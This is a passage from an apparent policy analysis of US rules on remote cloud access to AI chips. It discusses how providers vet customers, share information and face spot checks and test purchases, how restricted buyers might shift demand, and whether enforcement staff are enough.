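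If the director is telling the truth, a ten-day suspension will have delayed 138,240 GPU-hours of work on a real project. If the trading company is a front for a restricted user, that user has already received up to 96,768 GPU-hours during the week of questions. Waiting another 30 days would add 414,720, about 15 percent of what DeepSeek used for V3. If the shipping line had confirmed a $20 million contract and paid a deposit, the provider should have lifted the limit and recorded the explanation, so that the next login from Hanoi didn't restart the process.

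### Does the law reward not looking?

This review would cost the provider about $1.2 million a month in lost rent on the suspended GPUs and leave it with a file on the trading company. If the buyer were Chinese and the amounts larger, that file could give the provider "knowledge" and oblige it to get a licence or stop. A competitor that never asked would keep collecting rent and have no file that could create this obligation.

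The complaint that this rewards ignorance seems right only until a customer is flagged. A provider is legally safer if it never runs the test, but ignoring the result doesn't protect it. Once an analyst has recorded that a customer's money comes from an unexplained company, closing the case without an answer looks like conscious disregard, which BIS can treat as knowledge.

Providers that decline to test will still see some warning signs, because they need billing records to get paid and someone in sales usually negotiates a rental of hundreds of GPUs. BIS's ban on "self-blinding" covers information like this. It is less clear whether the ban covers a provider that never built a way to compare laptops and payment cards across accounts. The due diligence BIS now expects doesn't settle this, because it concerns who owns a customer.

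Providers can also have a financial incentive to ignore a flag. Suppose a tenant pays $26 million a year for 1,000 H100s and 30 percent of that is profit. US export law allows civil fines of up to twice the value of a transaction. If BIS counted a year's rent as the value and imposed the maximum, the expected fine would exceed the profit only if the chance of getting caught were above 15 percent. The provider would probably worry more about losing its supply of chips, because that loss isn't capped as the fine is.

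A provider can take decisions about a flagged account away from the salesperson whose bonus depends on that account, but regulators have to deal with competitors that never question their customers. Egan and Heim propose substantial fines for deliberate violations, coaching for companies that are trying to comply, and financial rewards for employees who report violations. The rewards seem especially useful because employees may know who the customer is even when the provider keeps few records. A regulator could also promise lighter treatment to providers that find a problem through their own reviews and report it promptly.

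### Why one provider sees only part of the work

Suppose a developer rents 300 H100s from each of three unrelated providers, using a different intermediary each time. Each provider sees about 40 percent of BIS's threshold, while the developer has almost 120 percent in total. A careful review by one provider may expose the intermediary it rented to, but it can't reveal the other 600 chips.

Dividing the work this way may also be legal. Three unlinked data centres with 300 chips each would probably not need a licence, even if everyone knew about the developer. If all three providers rented space in the same building, or in linked ones, the chips might be counted together. By sharing information, the providers would then see a possible violation that none of them could see alone.

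In 2023, Egan and Heim proposed that providers share information to find customers who split their purchases. They noted that US antitrust law may restrict such sharing, since competitors could use a list of big customers and their purchases to divide up a market or poach clients. They recommended that the Commerce Department work with the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission on public guidance, or that Congress protect such sharing by law. They saw some hope in an earlier statement by the two antitrust authorities that well-designed sharing about cybersecurity threats was unlikely to raise concerns.

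The PATRIOT Act of 2001 explicitly protects banks that tell each other about customers they suspect of money laundering. Some AI developers evidently share information about users too, since Anthropic knew that other companies had seen some of the users behind its networks of false accounts. Similar sharing could work among companies that rent out chips.

Sharing also makes mistakes more harmful. If the Singapore firm is innocent, a flag at one provider disrupts its work for a few weeks. If four providers receive the flag and all refuse its business, the firm may have nowhere to rent. It would be safer for providers to share the identifiers needed for a match, such as a payment card, rather than a verdict, and to let the customer see and contest what was shared.

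### Spot checks and test purchases

A government can do things that no provider can, such as ordering a bank to hand over records or questioning several providers about one customer. Egan and Heim thought a government team could investigate and spot-check each organisation that rented very large amounts of computing, because there were so few of them. They also suggested searching the dark web for undisclosed resale and letting the regulator order a provider to pause or stop a customer's service.

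An inspector making a spot check on a data centre could start with its ten largest customers and ask for the same outside evidence as in the Singapore case. This would test the provider's own checks as well as the customers' honesty, because the provider should already have found any unexplained trading company that an inspector can find in an afternoon.

Unlike spot checks, test purchases can show how often providers miss cases, because the inspector knows how many there are to find. Regulators already send teenagers into shops to see whether staff will sell them alcohol. BIS could set up a company whose ownership or payments look like those of a front, try to rent GPUs through it, and count how many providers agree. To test whether providers notice lending, it could recruit an established firm, hand its account to government engineers, and measure how long the provider takes to ask a question.

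If 12 of 60 test buyers got through, the checks' estimated failure rate would be 20 percent, with a plausible range of about 12 to 32 percent. Even 30 refusals in a row would be compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10 percent, so a handful of tests would be weak evidence that the checks work. At $3 per GPU-hour, renting 48 H100s for a month costs about $104,000, and 60 such tests would cost about $6.2 million. Many tests could be much shorter, and one that ended with a refusal at signup would cost almost nothing.

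The results would apply only to the disguises BIS had tried. A real lender, whose account has years of ordinary use, may be harder to detect than a government team. A 20 percent pass rate among test buyers also wouldn't mean that 20 percent of customers are fronts. Still, a measured failure rate for one kind of disguise would be better than the guesses available now.

### Where the demand goes

Some Chinese companies began to react before the November rule existed. They were contacting foreign data centres about reserving Nvidia capacity, and one large Chinese cloud company was discussing whether to secure some, according to a Reuters report that relied on three unnamed people and is summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026). Renting early was lawful, but it wouldn't protect a large tenant for long, because existing arrangements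 also need a licence after 90 days.

Early signs since then suggest a retreat from big foreign leases. Moonshot has reportedly given up a $150 million lease of B300s in Indonesia, and lenders have frozen loans to some projects in Southeast Asia, according to Huxiu's *中国AI大迁徙* ("China's great AI migration", 2026). Chan (2026) reports in *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* that Alibaba warned the rule could affect some of its data centre expansion abroad. 박 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* that a former Malaysian deputy trade minister expects weaker demand for AI computing across the region.

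Companies that still want Nvidia chips could turn to less careful providers or to countries with few checks. Egan and Heim warned in 2023 that the United States might push customers who value privacy towards places with looser rules if it acted alone. BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status under US export controls. That may already be having an effect. Malaysia said a few days before the rule came out that it was considering a law to oversee data centres and their use of advanced chips.

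Evaders could also use smaller arrangements, which may not even count as evasion below the threshold, but these are poorly suited to training a large model. Smuggled chips are much better for training, but they cost more to obtain and carry the risk of prosecution. They are also worse for Washington than rented chips, because nobody can switch them off.

Chinese companies will put up with a lot of inconvenience. Huxiu reports that in March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with 60 hard drives in their suitcases, carrying 80 terabytes of data for use on about 300 rented servers. This was before the new rule, and renting the servers was generally lawful. But the trip shows how a customer can bring in a training dataset without the large upload that a provider might be watching for.

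Domestic chips are the alternative that US providers can do least about. Huxiu reports that DeepSeek used about 1,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips to post-train (refine after initial training) a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. A new computing hub in Inner Mongolia is planned to have 800 megawatts of capacity, with the first 120 due within a year. But supply is tight. Moonshot temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers after releasing Kimi K3 because it lacked computing power, and other Chinese developers have raised prices and slowed major releases. Huxiu cites an estimate that Chinese companies could use the equivalent of a million H100s abroad, about three-quarters of them in Southeast Asia. Domestic factories could hardly replace that capacity in a few months.

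### Who would enforce the rule?

BIS says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule that BIS has to enforce. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen that happen before. The rule also brings BIS more paperwork, including case-by-case licence applications and monthly reports tied to the exemption for US-headquartered companies.

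The agency was already short of staff. Tan cites assessments by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that BIS was overstretched by controls on physical chips. Members of both parties have criticised proposed cuts to its budget, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. Powers (2026) writes in *Mind the Gap* that the Commerce Department is emphasising enforcement while engaging less with industry, which makes it harder for willing companies to comply.

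For comparison, the Treasury's financial crimes unit had a 2024 budget of $229 million and funding for 350 staff, and it relies on banks that spend billions on compliance. If BIS had 20 investigators for remote access and each closed ten cases a year, they could handle 200. A single provider that passed on every alarm from the broad test described earlier would send them more than a thousand. Providers therefore need to do most of the sorting, and BIS needs enough staff to check whether they do it honestly.

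Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the government hasn't explained how it will measure success. The number of licences or blacklisted companies would be a poor measure of how much computing restricted users still get. Test purchases repeated every year would be more informative.

### Delay or displacement?

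Supporters can favor tighter controls without believing they would stop everything. Restricted users who have to find 21 lenders, pay intermediaries or wait for scarce domestic chips will train fewer models, and later. A half-year delay can matter a great deal in a field that changes within months. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter on the industry, suggests that simultaneous US action against smuggled chips, rented chips and the copying of American models could widen the US lead from between three and six months to about nine. That is one commentator's guess, but it indicates the size of effect supporters have in mind. Tan also reports the argument that closing off remote access would strengthen Washington's position in bargaining over chip sales.

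Critics answer that the activity mostly moves elsewhere, often to places where the United States can see and influence it less. Tan describes cloud controls as a lever that Washington can pull only once. Imposing the controls gives Beijing another reason to replace American chips, and perhaps to retaliate, as it did in 2025 with restrictions on rare earths. The cost of vetting customers could also lead data centres in other countries to buy Chinese hardware, although Chinese suppliers currently have little to spare.

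Much of this disagreement is about time. The delay is probably real while domestic chips are scarce, and will shrink as Chinese production grows. The delay also depends on how much computing a company needs. One that needs 15,000 Blackwell chips has few places to get them unnoticed, while one that needs 48 H100s can probably find another seller within days. Intensive review is therefore much easier to justify for large accounts than for small ones.

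The reported fall in B300 rents since the rule is some early evidence that Chinese customers have not simply moved behind intermediaries, which would have kept the chips busy and should have kept rents higher. But operators may also be clearing out tenants before the licence deadline in February, and intermediaries take time to set up. If the same data centres fill up again in the spring with young, unknown companies, much of the demand will probably have returned under other names.
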